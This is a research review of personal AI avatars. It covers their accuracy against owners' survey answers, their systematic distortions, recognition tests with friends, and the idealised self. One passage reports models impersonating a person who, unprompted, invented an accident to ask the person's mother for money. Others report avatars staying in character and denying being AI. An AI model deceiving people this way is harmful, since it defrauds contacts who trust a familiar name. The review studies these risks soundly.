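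These figures also show that avatars can have high relative accuracy while barely outperforming a model that has no information about their owners. As a rough illustration, suppose people would have matched their own answers to the new questions with 82% accuracy, the rate implied by Twin-2K-500. The avatars' relative accuracy would then be about 91%, compared with about 90% for the model with no information and 77% for random answers. The true retest rate for these questions may differ, but the gap between the avatars and that model would stay small at any plausible rate. The nine-point gain over demographics in Park and colleagues' study is better evidence for their avatars than the 85% relative accuracy.

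Correlations between the avatars' answers and their owners' were higher for questions about personality, conflict and people's dealings with technology than for political questions. This is discouraging for Hidalgo's proposal to let software agents predict how citizens would vote.

They were also lower where one answer was more socially desirable, as with willingness to be an organ donor. The avatars seemed more likely than their owners to give the respectable answer, although Peng and colleagues call the evidence for this descriptive. This matters for whether an avatar presents an idealised version of its owner, and it also makes the avatar's predictions less accurate. If some owners admit to an unpopular view and all the avatars give answers that deny it, the avatars' answers don't show how those owners differ from the rest.

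### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then found five patterns in the avatars' errors. They hadn't pre-registered any predictions about them, so these patterns are more tentative than the scores above.

The first is insufficient individuation. The avatars' answers varied less than their owners' in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, an avatar's answer differed by 17.5% of the scale from the answer the model gave with an empty profile, and by 25.2% from the owner's. The personal data moved the model away from its default answer, usually in the right direction, but not far enough.

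The second is stereotyping. The full avatars' answers were even closer to those of the versions given only demographic facts, differing by 0.132 of the scale, and Peng and colleagues infer that the avatars relied heavily on demographics and neglected the rest. The similarity is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because two answers from the same model tend to resemble each other more than either resembles a person's answer, which is partly noise, even if the model uses the data well. A study of hidden fees and surcharges offers more direct evidence. Conservative participants supported price regulation less than liberal ones did, and the avatars reproduced this difference but exaggerated liberals' support.

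The third distortion is representation bias. The avatars were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues suspect that the base model's training data represents these groups better. For moderates, there may be a simpler reason. They probably give more answers near the middle of the scale, where the guesses of a model that avoids extremes also fall.

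The fourth is a set of ideological biases. The avatars expressed more trust in other people than their owners did, and more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. When rating creativity, they marked ideas down for coming from humans. An owner who distrusts technology could therefore have an avatar that gives answers that favor it.

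The avatars were too rational and too well informed to match their owners, a pattern Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality. They answered factual questions about fees far more accurately than their owners did. The owners also showed the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular, but the avatars did not.

The exceptions involve the default effect, people's tendency to stick with whichever option someone has preselected for them. In a scenario about green energy, the participants showed this effect but their avatars didn't. A famous scenario about organ donation produced no such effect in the participants but a strong one in the avatars, probably because the base model learned the published result in training.

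A misinformation study with 1,003 participants found a similar pattern. Earlier research had found that reminding people to think about accuracy makes them better at sharing true headlines rather than false ones. In this study, the reminder had no detectable effect on how participants shared entertainment news, but it improved their avatars' choices. So an avatar can give the answer you would expect from psychology research on people in general, even when its owner does something else.

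People find such errors hard to anticipate. Peng and colleagues asked 68 respondents, mostly academics, managers and students, to predict the average results of five of the experiments. The group's predictions matched the human results, within the predictions' margin of error, in all five experiments, but matched the avatars' results in only two.

### Tests from 2026

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) repeated the original Twin-2K-500 test with six other models. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, similar to or slightly below the original result. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations within each person were much higher, as one would expect.

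Their results also support the finding on hyper-rationality. Of 16 effects that appeared in the human data, such as framing and anchoring, the models reproduced between 5 and 11. In one task, people see an arbitrary number before estimating how many African countries there are, and their estimates normally shift towards it. Avatars built on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, 99.95% of the time. In another scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that has risks of its own, but the highest refusal rate among the models with reported figures was 9.4%.

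Zhang and Ma mainly asked whether an avatar's score means the same thing as a person's. Suppose an avatar and its owner both score 4 out of 5 on openness to experience. The owner's answers about art and about abstract ideas may be correlated in a way that the avatar's are not, and the equal scores would then not mean the same thing. In one of their two personality datasets, more than half of the questions contributed differently to the trait scores for avatars than for people. Matching scores are therefore weak evidence that an avatar would answer the next question as its owner would.

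They also tested whether avatars could answer as of a particular time, using surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic. Adding the survey date and news from that period to the prompt barely changed accuracy, although the models usually identified the date correctly when asked. This is a problem for building something like Steinhart's "animator", which would reconstruct a diarist as they were on a chosen day. Adding a date to the prompt is unlikely to be enough, and the builder would probably have to restrict the archive to what the owner had written by then.

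#### A more favourable result

Kinzinger and Hartmann used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed people repeatedly since 1984. They gave the models up to 766 answers from each of 500 participants and tested them on 183 others. Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, and Qwen 3 had the highest correlation, 0.590, which is three times the average in the mega-study.

In one set of runs with Qwen 3, personal data raised accuracy from about 65% with an empty profile to 70.6% with basic demographics and 76.2% with the full profile. The full profile improved on demographics by 8.6 percentage points on questions where the model's default answer was often wrong, and by 2.2 points on the easiest questions. Qwen 3's answers varied about as much as people's did, while Gemma 4's varied less.

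Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German panel contains more information about what distinguishes one person from another. That may be part of the explanation, but the design of the test probably helped too. They chose the 183 test questions at random from the same survey as the other questions, and more than half were about migration, housing or employment. Even after near-duplicate questions are removed, someone's answers about their rent and job help a good deal in predicting their other answers about housing and work. Peng and colleagues' new studies often asked about subjects that the earlier answers hardly covered. Holding back whole topics for the test would show how much this overlap matters.

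If this explanation is right, an avatar should be more reliable on topics close to those its owner has already discussed, but a contact can't easily tell which topics these are. The study also used only a snapshot from 2023, despite the panel's long history, so it doesn't show whether an avatar can stay accurate as its owner changes.

Models given the original questions and answers were more accurate than models given a prose summary, at least when they had all the data. This finding is relevant to the memory summaries described in the previous section. The prose summaries lost detail. For example, one participant had chosen the lowest of six points for a statement about getting annoyed when others take attention away from her, but the summary said only that she doesn't get annoyed. The original questions and answers took nearly three times as many tokens as the summaries.

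#### Predicting personality from posts

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) came closer to how people build personal avatars. They gave models the Facebook posts of 125 users and had the models complete a 60-question personality test as each user. The test measures the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

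The posts helped in some cases but not others. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50 with the posts and 0.58 without them, but Gemma 7B's was 0.47 without them. Most models beat random draws from the general population's scores, though these are easy to beat because their own variation adds to the error.

Accuracy also varied widely between users. GPT-4's error for openness was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The typical user in this sample scored 4.25 out of 5 for openness, so a model that rated everyone as highly open would have a low average error despite large errors for the least open users. More generally, the models were more accurate for people who scored near the middle of a trait's range than for those at the extremes.

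In a further test, Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models each user's actual trait scores instead of the user's posts. Only GPT-4 used the scores convincingly, and mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. The smaller models had trouble answering consistently with a personality even when the prompt described it, so inferring personality from writing isn't the only difficulty.

Adding more text didn't reliably reduce the error either, although the researchers examined this in detail for only six users. The average user had written 867 words, so the result is weak evidence about an archive of hundreds of thousands of messages like the one in *Who are you?*. But many people who might want an avatar have also left only a modest amount of public writing.

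### Newer models and better data

These results may improve as the technology does, since some of the models tested are old. Di Cursi and colleagues used GPT-4 and three small open models, and they accept that newer commercial models might do better, particularly with long texts and explicit profiles.

The evidence so far doesn't show that newer models are clearly better at this. Peng and colleagues repeated the mega-study with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models, and none significantly outperformed GPT-4.1. Their best results came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to the minimum, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. In Zhang and Ma's tests, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 human effects, compared with 7 for two earlier DeepSeek models, but it was no more accurate. Kinzinger and Hartmann got their higher scores from fairly small models that run on a single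 graphics processor, so the choice of questions and data seems to matter more than model size.

Newer models might also get worse at predicting an owner's answers because of how they are trained. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, which found that the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant makes its behaviour less like people's. When asked how many countries Africa has, an avatar should give its owner's guess rather than the correct number expected of an assistant.

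Fine-tuning might counteract this, but attempts so far haven't. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers, and it did no better than the ordinary version. But they trained one model on everyone's questionnaires rather than a separate model on each owner's data, so the personal fine-tuning described in the previous section might still help. They also tried Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers trained on 10 million choices from psychology experiments. It was more accurate than plain Llama but did worse than GPT-4.1.

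Peng and colleagues accept that methods may improve, but reply that developers must know what is wrong to improve them. They propose a check for each distortion. For example, developers can compare how much avatars and owners vary, or test avatars on unfamiliar problems that people often get wrong. The researchers have published their data so others can run these checks on new methods.

Another of their analyses suggests that better models alone may not be enough. They trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on some participants' profiles and real answers to a question, then used it to predict other participants' answers to the same question. Even with 650 participants to learn from, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The avatars had seen no answers to the question, yet they matched the correlation XGBoost reached with around 180 participants.

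Peng and colleagues conclude that the 500 questions contain only limited information about how someone will answer a new one. This is plausible, but a better method might exceed 0.29. With hundreds of facts about each person and only 650 people, XGBoost could easily have missed useful patterns.

If data is the main constraint, it isn't clear what owners should add. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that adding more answers helped, but that adding the most varied ones first made no difference. Zhang and Ma found that a small set of answers closely related to a personality trait predicted it almost as well as the full set. These findings are compatible, since a larger collection is more likely to include something relevant. They suggest that an owner who wants an avatar to handle a particular subject should record opinions on that subject rather than rely on the model to infer them from other answers.

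Comparing avatars with their owners can also correct some errors. Zhang and Ma used a sample of real answers to adjust the rest, which removed most of the average difference between avatars' and people's trait scores. But this simple adjustment did little to improve correlations across people. It can correct for avatars being too agreeable on average without identifying the disagreeable owners.

Peng and colleagues suggest treating avatars as well-informed advisers rather than copies. This might suit Lennybot's callers, who mostly want sensible advice about their products. It would be less useful to Allaire's employees, who test proposals on his avatar to find out how he will react.

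## Can people who know the owner tell the avatar apart?

An avatar could match its owner's survey answers but sound nothing like the owner, or the reverse. A stranger can score survey answers, but a friend reading a chat compares it with their memory of the owner's jokes and typos, and of how easily the owner gets annoyed. The result therefore depends on the friend as well as the avatar. The owner's mother and a colleague might disagree about whether a message sounds like the owner, and either could be wrong.

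People who know the owner often rely on recognizing them when deciding whether to trust a message. Shi and colleagues found that models imitating a specific person would ask for money if the prompt included a payment account, even when not instructed to. In one example, the model told the person's mother about a concussion, a damaged car and more than $2,000 in medical bills.

### A game for three players

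Wellyanto and colleagues based their Personal Imitation Game on Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with two hidden players and must work out who is who. In the new version, the players all know each other. One of them, the target, chats normally while another pretends to be the target, and the judge has up to ten minutes to pick the real one. They must discuss a set topic, such as the elephant on the skyscraper. The rules forbid unrelated personal questions, like what the judge gave the target for a birthday, which would make the game too easy.

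The researchers first ran the game without any AI. Ten groups of three friends at a US university played three rounds each, swapping roles, with $10 at stake in every round. Judges picked the right person in 17 of the 30 rounds (56.7%), compared with about 15 expected from guessing. The game is hard even when the impostor is another student. Close friendship didn't reliably help: the closest group got all three rounds wrong, while the next two closest got all three right. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that knowing someone well helps the impersonator as well as the judge.

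The researchers then tested an avatar of their lead author, which drew on ten years of his messages. The judges were 20 of his male friends, who had known him for six and a half years on average and didn't know that an AI was involved. They took part in pairs. In the first round, the author was absent, and one friend in each pair judged between the avatar and the other friend, who pretended to be the author. The judge chose the avatar in 7 of the 10 pairs. After an all-human round to keep up the deception, each friend separately judged between the author and the avatar, and 13 of the 20 chose the author.

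Judges found the avatar more convincing than a friend's impression of the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and less convincing than the author in 13 of 20. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from chance. Random guessing would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time. The usual threshold for statistical significance would have required 9 of 10 rounds, or 15 of 20. If friends actually pick the author 65% of the time, a study would need about 85 rounds to have a good chance of showing it. The results also don't show that the avatar is indistinguishable from its owner, because they are compatible with friends picking the author anywhere from 43% to 82% of the time.

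The design also makes the two rates hard to compare. By the last round, every friend had read the avatar's messages, and half of them had spent a round imitating the author. The avatar probably had an advantage because each game had its own copy of it, while the author had to keep up two chats at once. He had also built the system, helped design the test and picked the judges from his friends.

At the end, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected that a player might be an AI. This may overstate their suspicion, since the researchers had just raised the possibility. At least 7 of the 13 who correctly picked the author had not suspected an AI. They presumably took the avatar for another friend imitating him, which suggests that an avatar can seem human and still not convince friends that it is its owner.

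### What gave the avatar away

The friends often recognised the author's style in the avatar's messages but thought it was overdone, with too many emojis. One friend noticed "Yo bruh" three times in messages with the same format. Another pointed out that the avatar wrote "let's gooooo" early in the chat, whereas the author usually saves it for the end. Six people complained about repetition, and others noticed vague answers to direct questions or a message that summed up the whole discussion.

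The avatar was also too agreeable. One friend called the other players incompetent and became suspicious of one who ignored the insult, because the author would have pushed back. Another thought the avatar sounded like the author but was less proactive.

The avatar also made little use of shared history. A friend who correctly identified the author cited his mention of New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The avatar received the same messages but didn't take up the subject. It seldom invented facts, but it once brought up the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, and left a friend wondering whether the author had ever been to New York.

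Some of these faults may come from the prompt. Wellyanto and colleagues told the model to stay on topic, which they think could have discouraged disagreement. They also warned it that a single incorrect detail could ruin the imitation, and this may have made it avoid mentioning the past altogether. A different prompt or a newer model than Gemini 1.5 Pro might do better, but they didn't test either.

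In the all-human games, the researchers identified twelve kinds of clue, but most groups relied on four: word choice, small habits like typos and emojis, signs of diligence, and sociability. The judges rarely used a person's values or preferences. An avatar that copies its owner's emojis but not their values might therefore do quite well in this game, although it would be a poor guide to what its owner thinks.

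### One chat partner at a time

Shi and colleagues used a simpler test with many more people. They made AI avatars of 12 people, and 114 participants each chatted for three minutes with either someone they knew or that person's avatar, then said whether their partner was human. Some conversation topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, required little personal knowledge, while others, such as a favourite holiday, directly required it.

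Participants accepted the real person, whom they knew, as human in only 70.5% of chats. The best avatar passed as human in 44.4%. It used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the person's messages and combined with the three-tier memory. The best avatar without fine-tuning used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and passed in 25.0% of chats, while GPT-4o passed in 5.4%. The models without fine-tuning tended to sound too enthusiastic, which gave them away however many personal details they included.

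The memory seems to have contributed much less than the fine-tuning. Without it, the same Llama model passed in 42.1% of chats, a difference of 2.3 points, which is well within the margin of error. Memory did appear to help with personal topics, but models sometimes inserted a remembered detail where it didn't belong, which is nearly the opposite of the fault the author's friends noticed.

Participants did well when they asked about the present, such as where their partner was or what their partner thought of the recent Super Bowl halftime show. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work, because the models stayed in character. An avatar with web search and access to its owner's calendar could answer many questions about the present, so such questions may not stay useful for long.

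Friends and even siblings struggled to tell the avatar from its owner if they rarely texted the owner. Only how often people texted and how much experience they had with AI significantly predicted whether they could tell. A parent who usually phones might therefore be easy to fool by text. Most participants were computer science students in their early twenties, and Shi and colleagues suspect that avatars would fool other people more often.

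### Friends, strangers and automated judges

Guo and colleagues compared judges who knew the volunteer with judges who didn't. They asked the volunteer 60 questions and mixed the real replies with those of several avatars. Seven acquaintances, who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, ranked the replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Five strangers did the same with only a basic profile of the volunteer's education, work and demographics.

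The acquaintances ranked the real reply first more often than any avatar's. The strangers instead clearly preferred the replies of an avatar that used stored memories without fine-tuning, a type that the acquaintances found among the least convincing. A company that tested its avatars on strangers could therefore choose one that people who know the owner find unconvincing.

One question was whether the volunteer preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones. The volunteer chose big cities and gave a reason. The avatar that used only fine-tuning replied that both had their appeal and asked the question back. A stranger might well find this reply natural, but it avoids giving an opinion, much as the author's avatar avoided an argument.

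Among the acquaintances, combining fine-tuning (better for style) with retrieval (better for opinions) beat retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons and fine-tuning alone in 61%. The study had one volunteer and few judges, so a couple of judges with unusual tastes could shift these figures. The judges also saw single replies rather than conversations, so they had less chance to notice the repetition that bothered the author's friends.

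*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark instead of acquaintances, with 5,687 test items from Chinese microblogs, Telegram chats and eight novels. In one task, a model reads someone's earlier messages and picks that person's next reply from four options, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, averaging 76.2% across the three sources, with 53.9% on the microblogs and 90.2% on the characters from novels. The novels are freely available online and were probably in its training data, which may explain part of the difference.

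Models did worse when they had to write the reply. GPT-5, as judge, picked the best model's reply from four candidates 48.5% of the time. The models were better at vocabulary and opinions than at tone and remembering personal details. The poor memory fits the complaint about shared history, although no judge knew the people concerned.

Du and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that models remain considerably below the human baseline. Three annotators tried 50 of the multiple-choice items. Their majority vote was right on 66% and GPT-5 on 60%, a difference of three items. The annotators didn't know the microblog users, so the comparison also doesn't measure how well a friend would have done.

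### Why the percentages don't compare

Shi and colleagues' best avatar passed in 44.4% of chats, while the author's friends chose his avatar over him in 35% of rounds. These rates can't be compared directly, because a perfect copy would score differently in each experiment. It would pass in about 70.5% of Shi and colleagues' chats, the rate for real people, but win 50% of rounds in the friends' experiment, where judges had to choose one of two players.

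| Study | Judges | Decision | Best avatar | Perfect copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellyanto and colleagues | 20 friends of one man | Which of two players is he? | 35% | 50% |
| Shi and colleagues | 114 people who knew one of the 12 | Is this partner human? | 44.4% | 70.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | 7 acquaintances of one volunteer | Which reply is most plausible? | Behind the real replies | Level with them |

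Measured against a perfect copy, the author's avatar did slightly better than Shi and colleagues' (70% against 63%), but 20 rounds are too few to rank them. The test conditions also differed. The author's friends had ten minutes, couldn't ask unrelated personal questions and didn't know they might be talking to an AI. Shi and colleagues' participants had three minutes, often discussed personal topics and knew they were looking for an AI.

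In all of these experiments, participants were trying to judge who wrote what. Normally people assume a message comes from the person whose name is on it, so Wellyanto and colleagues expect avatars to pass for their owners more easily in everyday use. This seems right, at least until a contact has reason to doubt it.

### Is "twin" the right word?

Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, argue that calling these systems digital twins misleads people. The term comes from engineering, where it means a model continuously updated with data from a physical system. They describe three increasingly demanding things the term could mean when applied to a person, and argue that current avatars achieve none of them.

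The behaviourist reading is the least demanding. It requires an avatar to produce output much like its owner's, but not to predict the owner's exact words, since these vary with mood and recent conversations. Annoni and colleagues propose a test in which people who know the owner try to tell the owner's messages from the avatar's. If they can't do it reliably, the avatar is similar enough in that context. As evidence that avatars fail, Annoni and colleagues cite an experiment in which experts on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work and readers of a philosophy blog could largely tell his answers from those of a model fine-tuned on his writings.

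The results from Shi and colleagues and from Guo and colleagues support this conclusion, but the Personal Imitation Game exposes a problem with the proposed test. The author's friends couldn't reliably tell him from his avatar, so on a literal reading the avatar passed. However, the students in the all-human games couldn't reliably tell their friends from impostors either, and doing a good impression of a friend doesn't make a student that friend's twin. Passing is weak evidence that an avatar is a twin unless the test is large and hard enough for an ordinary impersonator to fail.

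Under the representational reading, the avatar must also have access to the information that shaped its owner, and must act as one coherent agent at work, at home and among friends. A model trained only on the philosopher Derek Parfit's writings would have no information about his passion for photography. A correct guess based on the fact that people like Parfit often enjoy photography wouldn't be enough. The survey avatars' apparent reliance on demographics suggests that such guesses are common. The author's avatar also made little use of his past, even though it had a much larger archive than most.

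The demand for coherence needs care, though, because people behave differently in different settings. The author wrote differently to his family and to his dates, and an avatar that didn't would be less like him. Annoni and colleagues can answer that they want consistent underlying patterns, not a uniform manner. Their complaint that a trained model is static while people change is weaker, because retrieval lets an avatar use this morning's messages without retraining.

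On the phenomenal reading, an avatar must also be conscious and experience a conversation much as its owner would. Annoni and colleagues think language models almost certainly aren't conscious. These experiments don't test for consciousness, since the judges saw only text. Mindware would need something like this kind of experience to become self-aware, as Rothblatt claims it does, but Lennybot can give useful advice without it.

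A defender of the term "digital twin" could reply that a partial likeness is enough for a stated use, as it already is in engineering. Annoni and colleagues count a car's dashboard as a digital twin if sensors keep it up to date, even though it represents only a few facts about the car. An avatar could similarly represent only how Rachitsky answers questions about products. Annoni and colleagues concede that a partial match might justify qualified use of the term, but object that dividing a person into task-specific twins reduces them to a collection of outputs. Their objection is a good reason not to call such an avatar a copy of the person, but it doesn't rule out using one.

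Drivers can trust a speedometer because someone has checked it against the car's actual speed. To justify similar trust in Allaire's avatar, the defender would have to record its verdicts on a few dozen proposals and compare them with verdicts that Allaire reached independently. The recognition experiments can't replace this check, because they measure whether an avatar sounds like its owner. If the avatar did well, Allaire could fairly call it a model of how he reviews proposals, which is a much narrower claim than most people would understand by "twin".

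## Does an avatar show the actual self or an idealised one?

Several of the errors in the previous sections made the owner look better. The survey avatars tended to give more respectable answers than their owners did, and the chat avatar ignored an insult that a friend said its owner would have answered. Whether this makes an avatar idealised depends on what one compares it with.

Higgins (1987), in *Self-Discrepancy*, distinguishes three versions of the self. Your actual self consists of the attributes you believe you have, your ideal self of those you would like to have, and your ought self of those you believe you have a duty to have. People who matter to you, such as a parent or spouse, can also hold their own versions of all three. For example, a woman may wish to be a successful professional while her family believes she ought to be a housewife. Higgins proposed the theory to explain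 emotions. He argued that people who fall short of an ideal tend to feel disappointed or sad, while those who fall short of an obligation tend to feel afraid or restless.

All of these selves, including the actual self, are beliefs, and people can be wrong about how they behave. An avatar built from ten years of messages might therefore match its owner's behaviour but contradict their actual self in Higgins's sense.

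Behaviour also depends on the audience. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956), the sociologist Erving Goffman compared social life to theatre and observed that people try to keep those who see them in one role from seeing them in another. Someone who can't do this doesn't know which character to play from one moment to the next. An avatar that draws on one pooled archive for every contact has much the same problem.

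Robert, an invented example, runs a small building firm and has an avatar trained on his data. He is short-tempered in private messages to his brother and his foreman ("Told you twice. Thursday."), but gracious in public posts, where he thanks his patient clients and his wonderful team. He would like to be more patient. The archive, his description of himself, the base model and his later corrections can each make the avatar an idealised version of him.

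### The archive

Robert's public posts are the easiest material to collect, but he wrote them to make a good impression. He posted about the kitchen that turned out well but not about the argument over the invoice. An avatar that used only these posts would match them well, so it would be gracious, just as the Tinder-only prototype in *Who are you?* was flirty.

Private messages aren't a neutral record either. Robert may be curt with his foreman because they have worked together for years and neither minds, but a client who received the same messages would think worse of him. Adding private messages can therefore correct the flattery in his public posts, but it can also overcorrect unless the system tracks whom he was writing to. The design by Coll et al. does this, but for a new client it would have to imitate Robert's messages to other people, perhaps many of them to his foreman and his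 brother.

### The owner's description of himself

Builders often ask owners to describe themselves, for instance in a personality test or a short autobiography, and people tend to describe themselves favourably. Psychologists call this social desirability bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes a 1957 description of it, in which people "attribute to themselves statements which are desirable and reject those which are undesirable". Psychologists measure it with statements that sound admirable but are seldom entirely true, such as always being willing to admit a mistake.

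Robert calls himself "direct but fair" and rates his tendency to lose his temper at 2 out of 5. His brother would rate it at 4. Robert may sincerely believe his own rating.

Most of the fidelity studies can't detect this problem because they compare an avatar's answers with its owner's. If Robert's avatar also answers 2, it gets a perfect score even though both answers are flattering. The avatars in the mega-study gave even more respectable answers than their owners, so if the owners were already flattering themselves, the avatars were further from the owners' behaviour than the scores suggest. A builder could check for this by asking Robert's brother to complete the same questionnaire about Robert.

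### The base model

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) used a standard 100-question test of the Big Five personality traits on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Like people, the models skewed their answers towards what society regards as ideal.

*The Personality Trap* (2026) reports that research on several families of models has found this shift once a model can infer that it is being evaluated. The paper concludes that a questionnaire may partly measure this way of responding rather than a stable trait. It also cites three groups of researchers who argue against using self-report tests on models at all. Their objection matters less here, because an owner needs to know whether the model gives flattering answers, not whether it has a personality.

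A bigger limitation is that the model answers these tests as itself, whereas an avatar has to answer as Robert. The bias affects his avatar only if it persists when the prompt is full of information about him. The mega-study suggests that it does, since its avatars showed the bias even with hundreds of their owners' earlier answers in the prompt.

*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) tries to reduce the bias in simulated groups of survey respondents, and *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares people and models in survey experiments. But a method that corrects a simulated group's average won't necessarily help an individual owner, as Zhang and Ma's adjustment of trait scores showed. Robert needs his avatar to become less patient, but another owner may need a more patient one.

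In chat, the bias is more likely to appear as politeness. If a client asked for the third time when the tiles would arrive, Robert would write "Thursday, as I said." By default, the base model would probably write something closer to "No problem at all! They'll arrive on Thursday." Fine-tuning on his messages may help, since Shi and colleagues found that models that weren't fine-tuned tended to sound too enthusiastic.

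Robert wants to be patient, but he might find the polite reply gushing, so it may not reflect his ideal self. Higgins's ideals are held by the person or by people who matter to that person, whereas this manner comes from how a company trained its assistant, and every avatar built on that model starts with it.

### The owner's corrections

The closest experimental evidence suggests that owners would not idealise their avatars further by correcting whatever embarrasses them. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person, with instructions to replace negative thoughts with more constructive ones and to keep the writer's style.

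Participants rated both versions on five-point scales. On average, they rated the new version 0.61 points closer to the self they aspired to be but 1.29 points further from their current self. Their sense of ownership of the text fell by 1.93 points.

When participants edited the new version, some toned down wording that was too assertive or too positive. One softened a statement about committing to something because it sounded too certain to say out loud. Another complained that the model had "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". The more positive accounts reduced negative emotions for about 61% of participants. But one participant felt the positivity made "my dark side seem even darker", much as Higgins's theory would predict for someone who sees an ideal that seems out of reach.

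The study can't show how much a model idealises people when it isn't told to. It also had no comparison with a neutral rewrite, which might have reduced the sense of ownership almost as much. The participants were editing private accounts, so they had little reason to impress anyone. Robert, by contrast, would be correcting replies to clients, and he might be happy to keep one that made him look good.

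He can also correct only the mistakes he notices. If a reply offends a client, he will probably hear about it, but nobody will complain that a reply was kinder than he would have been. Suppose he flags ten replies as too harsh and none as too kind. If the system turns his corrections into notes, those notes will describe a more patient man than he is.

Corrections are also ambiguous. When Robert presses a thumbs-down button, he might mean "I wouldn't say that" (the avatar got his behaviour wrong), "I wish I didn't say things like that" (an ideal), or "I can't say that to a client" (an obligation). The button records all three the same way. A better product would ask which he meant, update its description of him only when the avatar had got him wrong, and store the rest as instructions about how to behave.

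A builder could investigate why Robert's avatar is gentler than he is by removing one source of data at a time. The builder would hold back 50 messages that Robert had already answered, have the avatar draft replies to them, and ask people to rate the harshness of the drafts and of Robert's real replies. The builder would then repeat the test without his public posts, then without his self-description, and then without his corrections. If the drafts were still much gentler than his real replies, the base model would be the most likely cause.

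### What people choose for visual avatars

Researchers have studied more directly which self people want to show, but mostly with visual avatars, the figures that represent people in games and virtual spaces. Loewen, Burris and Nacke (2021), in *Me, Myself, and Not-I*, surveyed 125 students who had played online games with customisable characters. Of these, 68 usually created an idealised version of themselves, 30 created someone distinctly different, and 27 made the character as realistic and similar to themselves as possible.

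The students also rated how important ten values, such as power and self-direction, were to their actual, ideal and ought selves. The average gap between actual and ideal was 2.57 points among those who idealised their characters and 1.81 among those who made realistic ones. This fits the idea that people idealise more when they feel further from their ideals, but the difference is small on a scale from −2 to 14. Students whose characters were distinctly different from themselves had the largest gap between their actual and ought selves. Loewen and colleagues suggest that such characters let players escape other people's demands. A single survey can't show whether any of these gaps caused the students' choice of character.

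Fong (2017), in *Reflecting and Shaping the Self Through Avatars*, tested whether people idealise their avatars to make up for feeling inadequate. A psychological threat did not lead participants to create more idealised avatars. In another of her studies, customised avatars conveyed something accurate about their creators' personalities, so people don't hide themselves completely even when they control every detail.

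A much larger survey found that few people asked for an idealised avatar. Mikhailova, Shidujaman and Döring (2026), in *Myself, Reimagined*, asked German adults what mattered to them in an avatar that represents them, and analysed 1,672 answers. About 60% of respondents mentioned a realistic appearance, and only 3% mentioned an idealised one. A 33-year-old woman thought it would make no sense to use an avatar with friends or relatives if it didn't look like her. A 71-year-old man wanted to appear "better or more positive than I am".

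The setting probably explains part of the difference between the Germans' 3% and the 54% of students who idealised their game characters. The Germans were thinking about conversations, often with people who knew them. But the questions also differed. The students had to choose one of three options, whereas the Germans answered in their own words after looking at nine ready-made avatars of varying realism, which may have prompted them to think about realism.

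The 3% may also understate how many people want to appear better than they are. Another 26% wanted a friendly or expressive avatar, which the researchers counted separately from idealisation. A friendly avatar is accurate for someone who is naturally warm, but it would make Robert seem friendlier than he is.

All these studies concern appearance or game characters. Someone who wants an avatar that looks like them may still want it to behave better than they do. None of the studies examined whether an agent that acts for its owner should copy the owner's biases or correct them, and findings about hair and body shape are weak evidence on that question.

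### A deliberately improved self

Some designers idealise the owner on purpose. In *AI Twin*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a self-clone that speaks better English than its owner. They drew on the linguist Zoltán Dörnyei, who applied the idea of an ideal self to language learners. According to his theory, learners who can vividly imagine themselves speaking fluently are more motivated to reach that level.

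The learner first records about 30 seconds of speech, which software uses to clone their voice. They then role-play an everyday conversation with an AI partner. If the learner says "I want one hot latte... medium size", a language model turns this into "Can I have a medium hot latte?" and the software says it in the cloned voice. The AI partner replies as if the learner had spoken the improved sentence.

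Twenty Korean adults tried this and two alternatives in random order, all within an hour. One alternative gave them written corrections, and the other rephrased their sentences in the same way but in a neutral American voice.

| Average score out of 6 | Written corrections | Neutral voice | Learner's own voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional engagement | 4.03 | 4.77 | 4.83 |
| Cognitive engagement | 4.69 | 4.66 | 4.79 |
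| Behavioural engagement | 4.48 | 4.55 | 4.60 |

Emotional engagement, which covered feelings such as enjoyment and anxiety, was higher with both kinds of rephrasing than with written corrections, but the learner's own voice did no measurably better than the neutral one. The small differences in the other two rows could easily be due to chance. The scores are therefore good evidence that rephrasing helps, but only weak evidence that hearing an improved version of oneself does.

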